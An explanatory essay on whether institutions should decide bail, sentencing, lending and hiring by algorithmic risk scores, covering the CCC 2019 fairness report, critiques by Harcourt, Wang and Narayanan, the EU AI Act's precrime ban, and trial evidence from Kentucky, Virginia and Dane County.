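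This argument is against unequal standards, so an agency could also satisfy it by checking its officials' predictions. Grove and Meehl thought that a trainee or supervised clerk could track a formula's successes and failures over a couple of years. That would be fairly easy for a clinic that sees how its patients turn out, but harder for courts and lenders because of selective labels.

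## The case for keeping scores under regulation: the Computing Community Consortium report of 2019

Ludwig and Mullainathan want agencies to use scores under closer supervision. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) had set out a version of that position two years earlier, after a workshop at Harvard on 22 and 23 May 2019. David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Rakesh Vohra, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the workshop. Parkes lists the CCC report under both their names among his publications, although they present it as a synthesis of what the participants said.

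According to *Economics and Fairness Workshop Report Released* (Douglas, 2019), the workshop lasted a day and a half and brought together computer scientists, economists, legal experts, policy makers and business leaders. Of the 37 people on the participant list, 30 came from universities. One person each came from Uber, the interview-scoring company HireVue, a federal bank regulator and the National Science Foundation, which paid for the work. The other three worked for the organisers.

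The CCC had held a workshop on fairness in March 2018. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) concluded from it that the basic science was still "nascent". The 2019 workshop gave more weight to economics, and therefore to how people respond to a score once it is in use.

### Why an old practice raises new concerns

The CCC accepts that scoring is about a century old and that the usual complaints about it apply to human judgement too. A parole board can discriminate against people of one religion or fail to treat a prisoner as an individual, and somebody has to decide how it works. The report gives three reasons to worry more about software.

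One is scale. Suppose ten employers each have a manager who wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and the managers err independently. A suitable person who applies to all ten has about one chance in ten million of being refused by all of them. If all ten employers instead use the same program, which also wrongly rejects 20% but always rejects the same people, one suitable applicant in five will be refused by all ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a comparison of accuracy like Meehl's wouldn't show the difference. Real managers share some prejudices, so the true difference is smaller, and a single systematic error is also easier to correct once somebody finds it.

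Success in one setting also encourages people to use a score in others, as insurers did with credit files. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, repeats the writer Cathy O'Neil's warning about employers who treat bad credit as a sign of irresponsibility. Someone refused a job over a poor credit score will probably fall further behind on their debts, which lowers the score again. Louisiana's TIGER also changed purpose, though it stayed within the prison system.

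The third reason is accountability. It's often unclear who is responsible for a prediction, how to appeal it, or how to get the software to consider a fact its designers left out, whereas a manager can at least listen to an explanation.

The CCC doesn't conclude that organisations should give up scores. A score that fails some test of fairness may still lead to better decisions than people were making without it. The report cites a study by Bo Cowgill, one of the participants, in which résumé-screening software reduced discrimination against candidates with unconventional backgrounds. On this view, a score should be compared with the existing way of deciding, as Grove and Meehl also wanted.

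### Circumstances and effort

The CCC starts with a principle for judging whether an unequal outcome is unfair, one associated with the economist John Roemer, who attended the workshop. The principle divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, such as race, height and social origin, which the person can't control, and effort, for which the person is responsible. If two people make the same effort but end up unequal because of their circumstances, the inequality is unacceptable and justifies intervention. Inequality may be acceptable when people in the same circumstances make different efforts.

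Two borrowers have each put aside a tenth of their pay for ten years. The first borrower's parents paid for university, while the second used most of those savings to pay off student loans. A scorecard that gives points for money in the bank will favour the first borrower because of circumstance. A third borrower who had rich parents but never saved would lose points through lack of effort.

Real records rarely separate effort from circumstances. At Joliet, men with regular work before prison violated parole far less often than men with none, but a work record reflects both a man's diligence and whether anyone would hire him. Circumstances also affect how much effort seems worthwhile, since someone who expects employers to turn them away has less reason to train. The CCC mentions one study that avoided this problem by studying only very young people, whom nobody would hold responsible for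 their situation. Some philosophers reject the principle itself. Robert Nozick thought people were entitled to benefit from their genetic luck, while the report cites John Rawls for the view that everyone should have a minimum level of welfare whatever their effort.

A harder problem for scoring is that prediction doesn't require the distinction. A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay and doesn't need to know why. Anyone who wants a score to follow Roemer's principle therefore has to impose it, perhaps by removing facts that predict well or by using a bad score to offer help instead of punishment.

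### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists also distinguish two reasons for discriminating. An employer who turns down a qualified woman because he dislikes working with women is engaging in taste-based discrimination. If he instead turns her down because he believes that women leave sooner on average, and uses her sex to guess how long she will stay, the discrimination is statistical.

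Suppose a lender gets 600 applications from each of two groups. In the first group 10% would default, and in the second 20%. The lender loses money on any set of loans with a default rate above 15%. If it knows only which group each applicant belongs to, it will refuse everyone in the second group, even if it bears them no ill will. Now suppose it can also get payment records, and approves everyone with a clean record.

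| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, approved | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, would default | 25 (5%) | 15 (5%) |
| Poor record, refused | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, would default | 35 (35%) | 105 (35%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 65 of 540 (12%) | 195 of 480 (41%) |

Once the lender has the records, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing to the prediction, so the lender no longer has a reason for statistical discrimination. This is why the CCC says that better information can reduce or end such discrimination. But the lender still approves 83% of the first group and only 50% of the second, which may be a disparate impact even though the disparate treatment has ended.

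Taste-based and statistical discrimination call for different remedies. An employer who rejects good workers out of prejudice may lose them to rivals who don't share it, so competition tends to weaken taste-based discrimination. Competition does little about the lender with no payment records, because refusing the second group is profitable. The CCC admits that economists know less about how to reduce statistical discrimination, apart from supplying better information.

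Software can also make the first kind look like the second, as the program at St George's did when it copied the school's selectors.

### Competing definitions and biased data

Whether the lender in the table is now fair depends on the definition of fairness. It holds everyone to the same standard of risk, and it treats similar people similarly if a payment record is the right measure of similarity. But it refuses 41% of the good borrowers in the second group and 12% of those in the first, so it fails a test that requires equal error rates. The CCC cites proofs that a decision maker usually can't satisfy several such tests at once, and notes that this applies equally to human decisions and software.

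Forcing the error rates to match could also hurt the people it was meant to help. The lender could match the rates by approving more people with poor records in the second group, but about a third of those people would default and damage their credit further. Some economists would therefore judge each policy by its effect on people's welfare instead of by these tests. In medicine, where doctors may use traits such as sex, another proposal is to give each group its own rule and check that no group would prefer another group's rule.

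All these definitions rely on data that may be biased. The CCC gives the example of facial recognition, which performed worse on dark-skinned people partly because developers had trained it on too few of their faces. Matthews reports that some commercial software had error rates of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. In the lending example, the second group's records might look poor because the bureaus never received data on its members' rent payments. The equal default rates in the table would then hide an unequal chance of building a clean record.

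Using a score can also bias the data that later scores rely on. Matthews describes police adopting a system designed to predict earthquakes. Forecasts don't affect where earthquakes happen, but when a forecast leads police to send more officers to a neighbourhood, the number of arrests there changes, and those arrests go into the next forecast.

### What the law lets employers infer

The CCC remarks in passing, without naming a law, that US law allows some statistical discrimination if the decision maker can prove that decisions using only other information would be statistically worse. The remark makes the law on hiring and pay sound much more permissive than it is.

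The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female employees and 10,000 male ones. It required women to pay 14.84% more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average and so collect their pensions for longer. Both sides agreed that the average was correct, but in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the department had violated Title VII, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. The department also could not defend itself by showing that women's pensions cost more. The Court added that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race, but that Title VII would not allow unequal pay on that basis either.

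Title VII, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, has an exception that allows an employer to hire by religion, sex or national origin where that is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The courts read this narrowly. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc* (1991), a battery maker had barred women from jobs involving lead unless they had medical proof that they couldn't have children. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because fertile women could make batteries as well as anyone else, and it again refused to accept extra cost as a justification.

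The closest match to the CCC's wording comes from a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court case about age. The Court held that an employer could use age as a stand-in for the ability to work safely if it had reasonable cause to believe that all or substantially all people over the age limit would be unsafe, or if it showed that assessing them individually was highly impractical. The same standard applies to the Title VII exception, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Age Discrimination*.

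That standard is much harder to meet than showing that a score predicts better with the trait than without it. Suppose a hiring score makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants when it ignores sex and 190 when it counts sex. The employer could count sex under the CCC's description but not under Title VII, because the small gain in accuracy doesn't show that nearly all the women would be unable to do the job.

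Race or colour can never be an occupational qualification, according to *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination* from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. The U.S. Code also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer therefore can't use separate thresholds to equalise a test's error rates, even if its aim is to help the group that does worse.

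When a neutral test has a disparate impact, employers do have to prove something similar to what the CCC describes, namely that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. But this defence covers tests that don't use the protected trait, and under the statute it can't excuse intentional discrimination.

Outside employment, the remark is partly right. Under the CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound credit score may count age but not race or sex. Criminal justice agencies have used sex openly, as in PATTERN and Virginia's sentencing worksheet. Whether someone may act on a true average depends on the trait and the setting, which the CCC's sentence does not address.

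### What the CCC recommends

The report is clearer about what organisations should do after they start using a score. The CCC wants them to measure what happens to people, because predictions of a score's effects can miss the indirect ones. For example, applicants may fill their résumés with keywords that software scores highly, or a firm that used to want analytical skills may start to value people skills.

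The effect of a score is hard to measure because an official might have made the same decision without it. A randomised trial would measure it where people would accept one. For lending, the CCC mentions approving a random selection of applicants below the threshold, an experiment like Monedo's.

When researchers can't randomise, they can sometimes compare people just above and just below a threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a probation office gives intensive supervision to everyone who scores at least 70. People who score 69 and 70 should be nearly identical apart from the supervision. If 30% of those scoring 69 reoffend and 24% of those scoring 70 do, supervision probably prevented about six people in every 100 from reoffending. The result applies only to people near the threshold, and it becomes unreliable if officers adjust scores to get the treatment they prefer.

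The CCC also wants people in each field to discuss and choose measures of fairness that suit it, since no single measure works everywhere. Even within one field, a single measure can miss large disparities. For example, an employer with 100 applicants from each of four groups might hire 20 White men, 40 White women, 40 Black men and 20 Black women. That makes 60 men and 60 women, and 60 White people and 60 Black people, so a check by sex or by race alone would find no disparity, even though Black women were hired at half the rate of Black men.

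Regulators can't check any of this unless they can observe how a system behaves, including what the people using it do. The CCC would ideally let them see the whole process, from the data to the final decision, but warns that such openness can conflict with privacy, discourage innovation and change people's behaviour. It doesn't say how to settle these conflicts.

The report finally advises looking beyond prediction. Participants worried that researchers define problems too narrowly. A court that asks only whether a defendant will miss a hearing is left to choose between jail and release, but if it also asks why people miss hearings, it may find obstacles that it could remove. Likewise, choosing fairly among job applicants does not help people who were too disadvantaged to apply.

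### The questions it leaves open

Much of the report consists of questions, 16 of them in lettered lists. Some concern online platforms, for example who should prevent discrimination when a website connects employers with workers. Another concerns the popular theory that algorithms are unfair because the teams that build them lack diversity. The CCC found no systematic evidence of how biased programmers or more diverse teams affect the results.

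The most important questions for the governance of scores are these:

- How do officials use the scores they receive, and do they depart from them in systematic ways?
- Which parts of a decision should software handle, and which should people handle?
- When should the law control what goes into a score (input regulation), and when should it control the results (output regulation)?
- If the law controls inputs, which stage of building the score should it cover?
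- Does regulation lead firms to abandon scores for methods that are harder to inspect?
- Who is responsible for a prediction, and how can someone appeal against it?

A ban on using applicants' sex is an input rule, and the CCC notes that some people favour such rules because they are easier to monitor. But the ban would not have caught Amazon's tool, which inferred sex from ordinary words. An output rule on the share of women selected might have caught it, though an employer could meet that rule and still choose poor candidates of both sexes. Input rules can apply to the training data, the list of variables, the method or the threshold, and a rule about one may not restrict the others.

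The question about firms abandoning scores raises the same worry as Grove and Meehl's complaint about double standards. The CCC gives no evidence on how often firms abandon scores. It says only that badly designed rules impose costs on firms and can harm individuals.

### Criticisms and another set of principles

The report's biggest weakness as a guide to policy is that it proposes no statute, no regulator and no remedy for someone treated unfairly because of a score. An official who agreed with all of it would still not know what to require of a lender or what to do if the lender refused. A list of questions was still reasonable, because the CCC exists to shape research agendas and bring them to funders. The report supports the case for regulating scores but does not show which regulation would work.

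The report also reflects the views of the workshop's participants. HireVue had a representative there in the year EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's tools, but no listed participant came from a court, a prison service or a group campaigning for people affected by scores. That may have influenced the report's questions. One is what prevents organisations from adopting automated decisions, alongside what causes harm. The report never directly addresses when an organisation should refuse to use a score, although its concern about narrow thinking comes close.

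The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has been more definite. Matthews explains the seven principles that its US and European policy councils issued in 2017, which included records that auditors could check and a way for people to challenge decisions. Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), in *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, expanded the list to nine and called on policy makers to require audit trails.

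The ACM's statement answers some questions that the CCC left open. Under the statement, an organisation is responsible for decisions made with an algorithm even if it can't explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result. The CCC mentions the conflict between openness and innovation but doesn't discuss it further. Baeza-Yates and Matthews say that trade secrets may justify limiting access to qualified people, but not blocking outside scrutiny. They want stricter transparency requirements for systems with a larger impact, including those used in hiring and credit. They would also rule out from the start projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from photographs of faces.

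But these are a professional society's principles, and a company can ignore them without penalty. The ACM statement leaves liability to "law and public policy" and says little about the economic questions discussed at the Harvard workshop, such as whether a firm facing strict rules would improve the score it uses or stop using one.

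## The case against deciding by prediction

The ACM's principles would rule out scores with no scientific basis. Some critics object even to scores that predict fairly well. Some of their arguments apply to many more uses of scores than others do, and most are stronger against jailing people on the basis of a score than against refusing them loans.

### How accurate targeting can raise crime

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, in *Against Prediction* (2007), opposed using group statistics to decide whom police search, how long judges imprison people and whom parole boards release. In his best-known argument, he accepts the usual goal of reducing crime and the usual assumption that people respond to the risk of getting caught. Police can carry out only so many searches, so if they search one group more, they have to search everyone else less. Some people outside that group may then decide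 to commit crimes because they are less likely to be caught.

Suppose police can search 500 of the 5,000 drivers on a road. When they search everyone at the same rate, 20% of drivers in a group of 1,000 carry drugs, and 10% of the other 4,000 do. The police then triple the search rate for the smaller group and halve it for the larger one. Drivers in the smaller group have few other ways to earn money, so most of those who carry drugs continue. The larger group responds more to the change in its search rate, and more of its drivers start carrying drugs.

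| | Equal search rates | Smaller group targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group searched | 100 | 300 |
| Smaller group carrying drugs | 200 (20%) | 180 (18%) |
| Larger group searched | 400 | 200 |
| Larger group carrying drugs | 400 (10%) | 480 (12%) |
| All carriers | 600 | 660 |
| Carriers caught | 60 | 78 |

The police now catch 30% more carriers, but there are 10% more carriers on the road. A department that judged itself by successful searches would think the policy was working. The policy would have reduced the total number of carriers, to 580, if carrying in the smaller group had fallen to 10%.

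Whether targeting backfires therefore depends on how strongly each group responds, which economists call its elasticity. Shalizi observes in *Harcourt contra divinationem* that nobody knows these elasticities in most real cases, and Harcourt concedes in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches don't include them. Harcourt has shown that accurate targeting can backfire, but not how often it does.

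Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, replies that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. Police who knew the figures in the table would take account of how each group responds as well as how often it offends, and that would still be profiling. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, similarly blames the choice to maximise successful searches, which are easy to measure, rather than minimise crime. Both are right in theory, but a department can't follow their advice until it has measured how people respond, which is much harder than counting arrests.

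Harcourt also describes a "ratchet effect". In the example, the targeted group makes up 27% of carriers but 69% of those caught. If police then divide next year's searches in proportion to arrests, that group's share of searches will rise from 60% to 69%. Margalioth objects that this requires police to make an obvious logical mistake, and Barnes thinks an unbiased sample would correct it. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross 2008) explains that Harcourt's remedy is for police to search at random, which would also supply the unbiased sample Barnes wants.

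The argument about elasticity applies to any score that moves limited enforcement from some people to others who can notice the change, such as a score for choosing tax audits. It may also apply to sentencing, if shorter terms for people with clean records make a first offence more tempting. It has little force against credit scores, because borrowers who know that a missed payment will hurt their score have an extra reason to pay. It also has little force in hiring, where there is usually no offence to deter.

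### Seven objections and eight systems

Wang and colleagues make a broader case. They use "predictive optimisation" for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone uses the prediction to decide how to treat that person. The program at St George's doesn't qualify, because it copied past decisions and predicted nothing. Developers promise that these systems will be accurate, fair and efficient, and the paper gives seven reasons why they fail on those terms:

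- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but academic advice won't keep her there if she is moving to another city.
- **The outcome in the data is usually a proxy.** Optum's ImpactPro chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients often cost less than equally sick White patients, so the software underestimated their needs.
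- **The data come from different people or conditions.** One hospital algorithm learned that asthma patients had a low risk of readmission, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care.
- **Much of what happens to people is hard to predict.** Epic, a health software company, claimed that its sepsis tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76% of the time. A 2021 study put the figure at 63%.
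- **Adjusting the algorithm can't remove inequalities that began elsewhere.** It may even out a statistic and leave the causes alone.
- **Letting people challenge mistakes costs money.** A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to correct. Staff to hear appeals would use up some of the savings from automation.
- **People adapt to the score.** A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves.

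To test these objections, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. They picked eight that were still in use, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to study. These included COMPAS, HireVue, Upstart and a tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. For each of the 56 pairings of a system with an objection, they found at least some evidence, either in earlier research or through their own analysis.

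This is less conclusive than it sounds. They graded the evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 cases, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance system. They put this down largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, which is fair, but secrecy isn't evidence of a flaw. They also drew the objections from past controversies and recorded whether each one applied, not how much harm it did. Grove and Meehl could answer that parole boards and loan officers rely on poor proxies too, and that a system can do better than the people it replaces even if it falls short of its advertising.

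The paper's conclusion is more moderate than its title. Wang and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would do serious harm.

One alternative is a simple rule based on categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to groups such as healthcare workers and older people instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could understand the order, argue about it and plan around it. The order could also reward healthcare workers for the risks they had taken, which a ranking by predicted risk of death would not do. But age was on the list largely because it predicts death, so officials still used prediction, but less of it. Simple rules can also fail to serve their purpose.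 *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, cites research that found housing authorities put veterans ahead of households that were struggling badly with rent.

### Narayanan's objection to measuring disparities

Much of the research on these systems asks whether they treat groups equally. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks this is usually the wrong question. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's errors. Courts would still be using COMPAS to help decide whom to jail for crimes that had not happened, and defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge their scores. Comparing defendants with each other can't detect these wrongs, because they affect every defendant.

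Hiring is the clearest example. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. The tool could still pass a bias audit if it did this equally to every group. Employers also use such tools mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them, a difference that an audit of a single tool can't reveal.

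Narayanan also argues that no formula can settle how much inequality a company has to correct. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based, it said, on cost and efficiency. An investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in one of the chosen areas was less than half that of a White resident. Narayanan considers how far Amazon should make up for a history of segregation a political question, and warns that researchers who hide it inside a technical definition will meet resistance once the public notices.

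One reply is that measuring disparities has worked. It exposed the program at St George's, and Narayanan credits public pressure over discrimination with changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a risk tool used by British police. He also admits that it's hard to test whether small fixes delay bigger reforms. The objection shows that passing a bias audit isn't enough to justify a system, but it gives no reason to stop auditing, since a tool that fails an audit may still be unjust in the ordinary sense.

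### Jail for what someone might do

The objection to "precrime" is older than software. It starts from the principle that the state may punish people only for what they have done. Jailing someone because of a forecast takes away their freedom for something they haven't done and may never do. It also treats them as a hazard to contain rather than as a responsible person who could still choose to obey the law.

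Supporters of scores can reply that judges were already jailing people based on less accurate predictions. If courts are going to detain some defendants anyway, a better forecast could let them detain fewer, as in the New York simulation. This is a good argument for using scores, but it doesn't justify preventive detention itself.

The objection is strongest before trial, when the defendant is legally innocent, and when a judge lengthens a sentence because of a score. It is weaker for parole, because a prisoner denied parole is still serving a sentence for a crime he committed.

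Narayanan cites an attempt by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) to weigh the harms on both sides. They asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a particular length of time in jail. People thought even short spells in jail were so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify anyone that dangerous. Suppose, for example, that a month in jail is as bad as being robbed. Jailing ten people for a month, each with a 10% chance of robbing someone in that time, then inflicts ten such harms to prevent one robbery on average. Even if a victim's suffering should count for more than a defendant's, it would have to count for more than ten times as much to justify detention in this example.

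### Reminders instead of rankings

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, propose using data to find and then change the causes of crime and missed hearings. They point out that a ranking can help a judge decide whom not to release but is little help in improving anyone's chances. The court's response can also make the forecast come true. They cite research in which high bail, which often keeps people in jail until trial, led to more reoffending in the long run.

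Missed court dates are the best test of this approach, because many people miss them through forgetfulness or confusion. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah studied two cheap changes in New York City, where police issue summonses for minor offences such as drinking in public. A redesigned form put the court date and location at the top and stated clearly that missing court would lead to a warrant. It reduced failures to appear by 13%. In a separate randomised trial, text message reminders reduced them by 21%, from about 38% of people to about 30%.

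Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues later tested court-date reminders in a trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Courts issued warrants over missed dates for 12.1% of the clients who got no reminders and 9.7% of those who did. Reminders also reduced the share of clients jailed over a missed date from 6.6% to 5.2%. Earlier trials elsewhere had mixed results, so other courts can't count on reducing warrants or jailings by about a fifth.

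These reductions are close to the 24.7% that Kleinberg and colleagues projected from letting a model choose whom to jail in New York, and text reminders don't require jailing anyone. The comparison is rough because the projection came from a simulation and covered people who had been arrested, often for something more serious than public drinking. Reminders also won't stop someone who is determined to flee or to attack a witness. A court that reminded everyone would still have to decide what to do about those few people, but it would have less reason to rank the rest by risk.

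### When someone has to be chosen

A court can release nearly everyone, but an employer with ten jobs and 100 applicants has to turn 90 people away. Wang and colleagues accept that the case against prediction is weaker in cases like hiring. A rejected applicant can try another firm, while a defendant can't choose another court, and refusing someone an opportunity is generally less serious than imposing a burden on them. These differences shrink if many employers buy the same software, or if a loan applicant badly needs the money.

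They suggest a partial lottery for some scarce opportunities. If 40 of the 100 applicants meet the employer's minimum standard, each of the 40 would get a one-in-four chance. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan seem to disagree in their textbook, where they write that people wouldn't tolerate employers or lenders who decided by flipping a coin. The two positions are compatible if the employer uses chance only among people it has no good reason to rank. A lottery does little harm when the score it replaces is as unreliable as Retorio's, but it wastes useful information when a work test can identify better employees.

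Lotteries suit lending less well. A lender with enough money can approve everyone who meets its standard, and lending to someone who can't repay may leave that person worse off. But lenders can change circumstances too. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that offering different repayment options changes the default rate, so a borrower's risk depends partly on the loan. A lender that only ranks applicants won't learn which of them would have repaid on a different schedule. Lenders still need some forecast of who can repay, so in lending this argument supports using prediction better rather than abandoning it.

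### The European Union's ban

The European Union has written part of the precrime objection into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned selling, putting into service or using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the system relies solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence and lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

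The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban covers predictions of whether a person will commit a crime, so it generally doesn't apply to software that predicts only where crime will happen, or to credit and hiring scores.

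A system that flagged a man with no criminal record because of his debts and his birthplace would be illegal. But the Act classes law enforcement tools as "high-risk" if they predict offending or reoffending from more than profiling alone, and it allows high-risk tools under conditions. COMPAS counts a person's history of violence, so a European version would probably be high-risk. The ban would then not stop a court from detaining someone partly because of a score, as long as the score also counted what he had already done.

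## Do decisions improve when people are given scores?

When a court treats a score as one reason among several, a judge still makes the decision, and at many employers a recruiter does. Those who follow Meehl expect the score to correct some of the judge's or recruiter's mistakes. Critics expect people to ignore the score, or to follow it when it suits them.

A score's accuracy on past cases doesn't show whether it improves decisions, because the person who receives it may overrule it. Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and a model would release ten of the 30 and jail ten riskier people instead. If the judge accepts only two of the ten swaps, perhaps a fifth of the benefit remains. If the judge jails the ten riskier people but also keeps the original 30 in jail, the total rises to 40, a third more than before. The New York bail simulation left out both reactions. Ludwig and Mullainathan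 complain that people who build algorithms too often fail to study how officials will respond to them.

To find out whether scores improve decisions, researchers have to compare real decisions made with and without them. Comparing the years before and after a score is introduced is risky, because crime, laws and judges change too. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which cases come with a score. The two sets of cases are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the score. Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can use regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a score threshold. This shows whether crossing the threshold changes how people are treated, but not whether the whole system works better than the one before it.

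### Kentucky's law and Virginia's worksheet

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, unless the judge gave a reason for doing otherwise. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed the way they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only a little, and judges gradually went back to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. After allowing for different trends in different regions, Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention. The study's main weakness is that the law covered the whole state at once and also reformed drug sentencing, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the score.

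Virginia allows a better comparison because its sentencing worksheet covered only people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent record. It recommended an alternative to prison or jail for anyone who scored below a cut-off. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and got sentences about 23% shorter. The two groups had nearly identical scores, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the courts.

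Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences after the worksheet went statewide in 2002 with the change over the same years for offenders it didn't cover. The worksheet had almost no net effect on how many people went to prison or jail, or for how long. Courts became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. These changes should have reduced reoffending if the score helped judges identify risk, but there was no robust evidence that they did. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

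Judges' treatment of young defendants explains much of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so being young worsens a person's score on the worksheet, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one, and they often spared young offenders with bad scores. Even so, the worksheet raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by four percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, and young people's sentences would have grown by 53% relative to older people's. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall.

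Judges may depart from risk scores for reasons other than bad prediction, which complicates the evidence that they predict badly. A judge who gives probation to a 19-year-old with a high score may know that he is likely to reoffend but think him less to blame because of his age. A comparison that measures only reoffending counts this as a mistake, even though sentences have purposes other than preventing crime.

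The score also provided limited information. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model to see if they could do better, but even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

Gaps between Black and White defendants did not change detectably statewide, although the gap in sentence length may have grown moderately. The gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the worksheet, partly because judges there were more likely to be lenient with a White defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score.

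Sentences fell on average under Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, even though officials designed it so that a bad score permitted a longer sentence and a good score left the normal range unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a good score protected judges politically, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a terrible crime can point to the official assessment. This is only a guess, but several judges told them that releasing the wrong person is much worse for a judge's career than jailing the wrong person.

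These findings have limitations. About 30% of the people who seemed eligible for the non-violent worksheet never got a score. Most sentences result from plea bargains, so prosecutors made some of the decisions credited to judges.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a working criminal court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which tallies nine factors. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge got a printout with the scores and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer a case into one group.

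The judge could demand cash or release a defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return. The early results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year.

| | No score shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

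Chance could easily produce any of these differences, but a trial of this size can't detect small effects. The true effect on missed court dates could be anything from a fall of about three and a half percentage points to a rise of about four and a half. The trial therefore rules out a benefit as large as the eight-point drop that text reminders produced in New York, but not a modest improvement.

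There were hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. Imai and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive, and researchers who look at many subgroups will usually find a few like them by chance.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the score. This is difficult to measure because nobody knows how a defendant held on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment helps because the groups with and without scores should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the judge gives signature bonds to 50 people who then behave well in the group without scores, and to 53 in the group with them. Whatever the total number who would behave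 well, the judge has wrongly demanded cash from about three fewer people in the group with scores.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They also found that following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly because the tool was harsher. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though that test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about today's models.

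The trial also shows why agreement with a score is poor evidence of its influence. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases where the judge saw the printout and in 70% of cases where the judge didn't. Showing the recommendation changed the decision in only about one case in 18.

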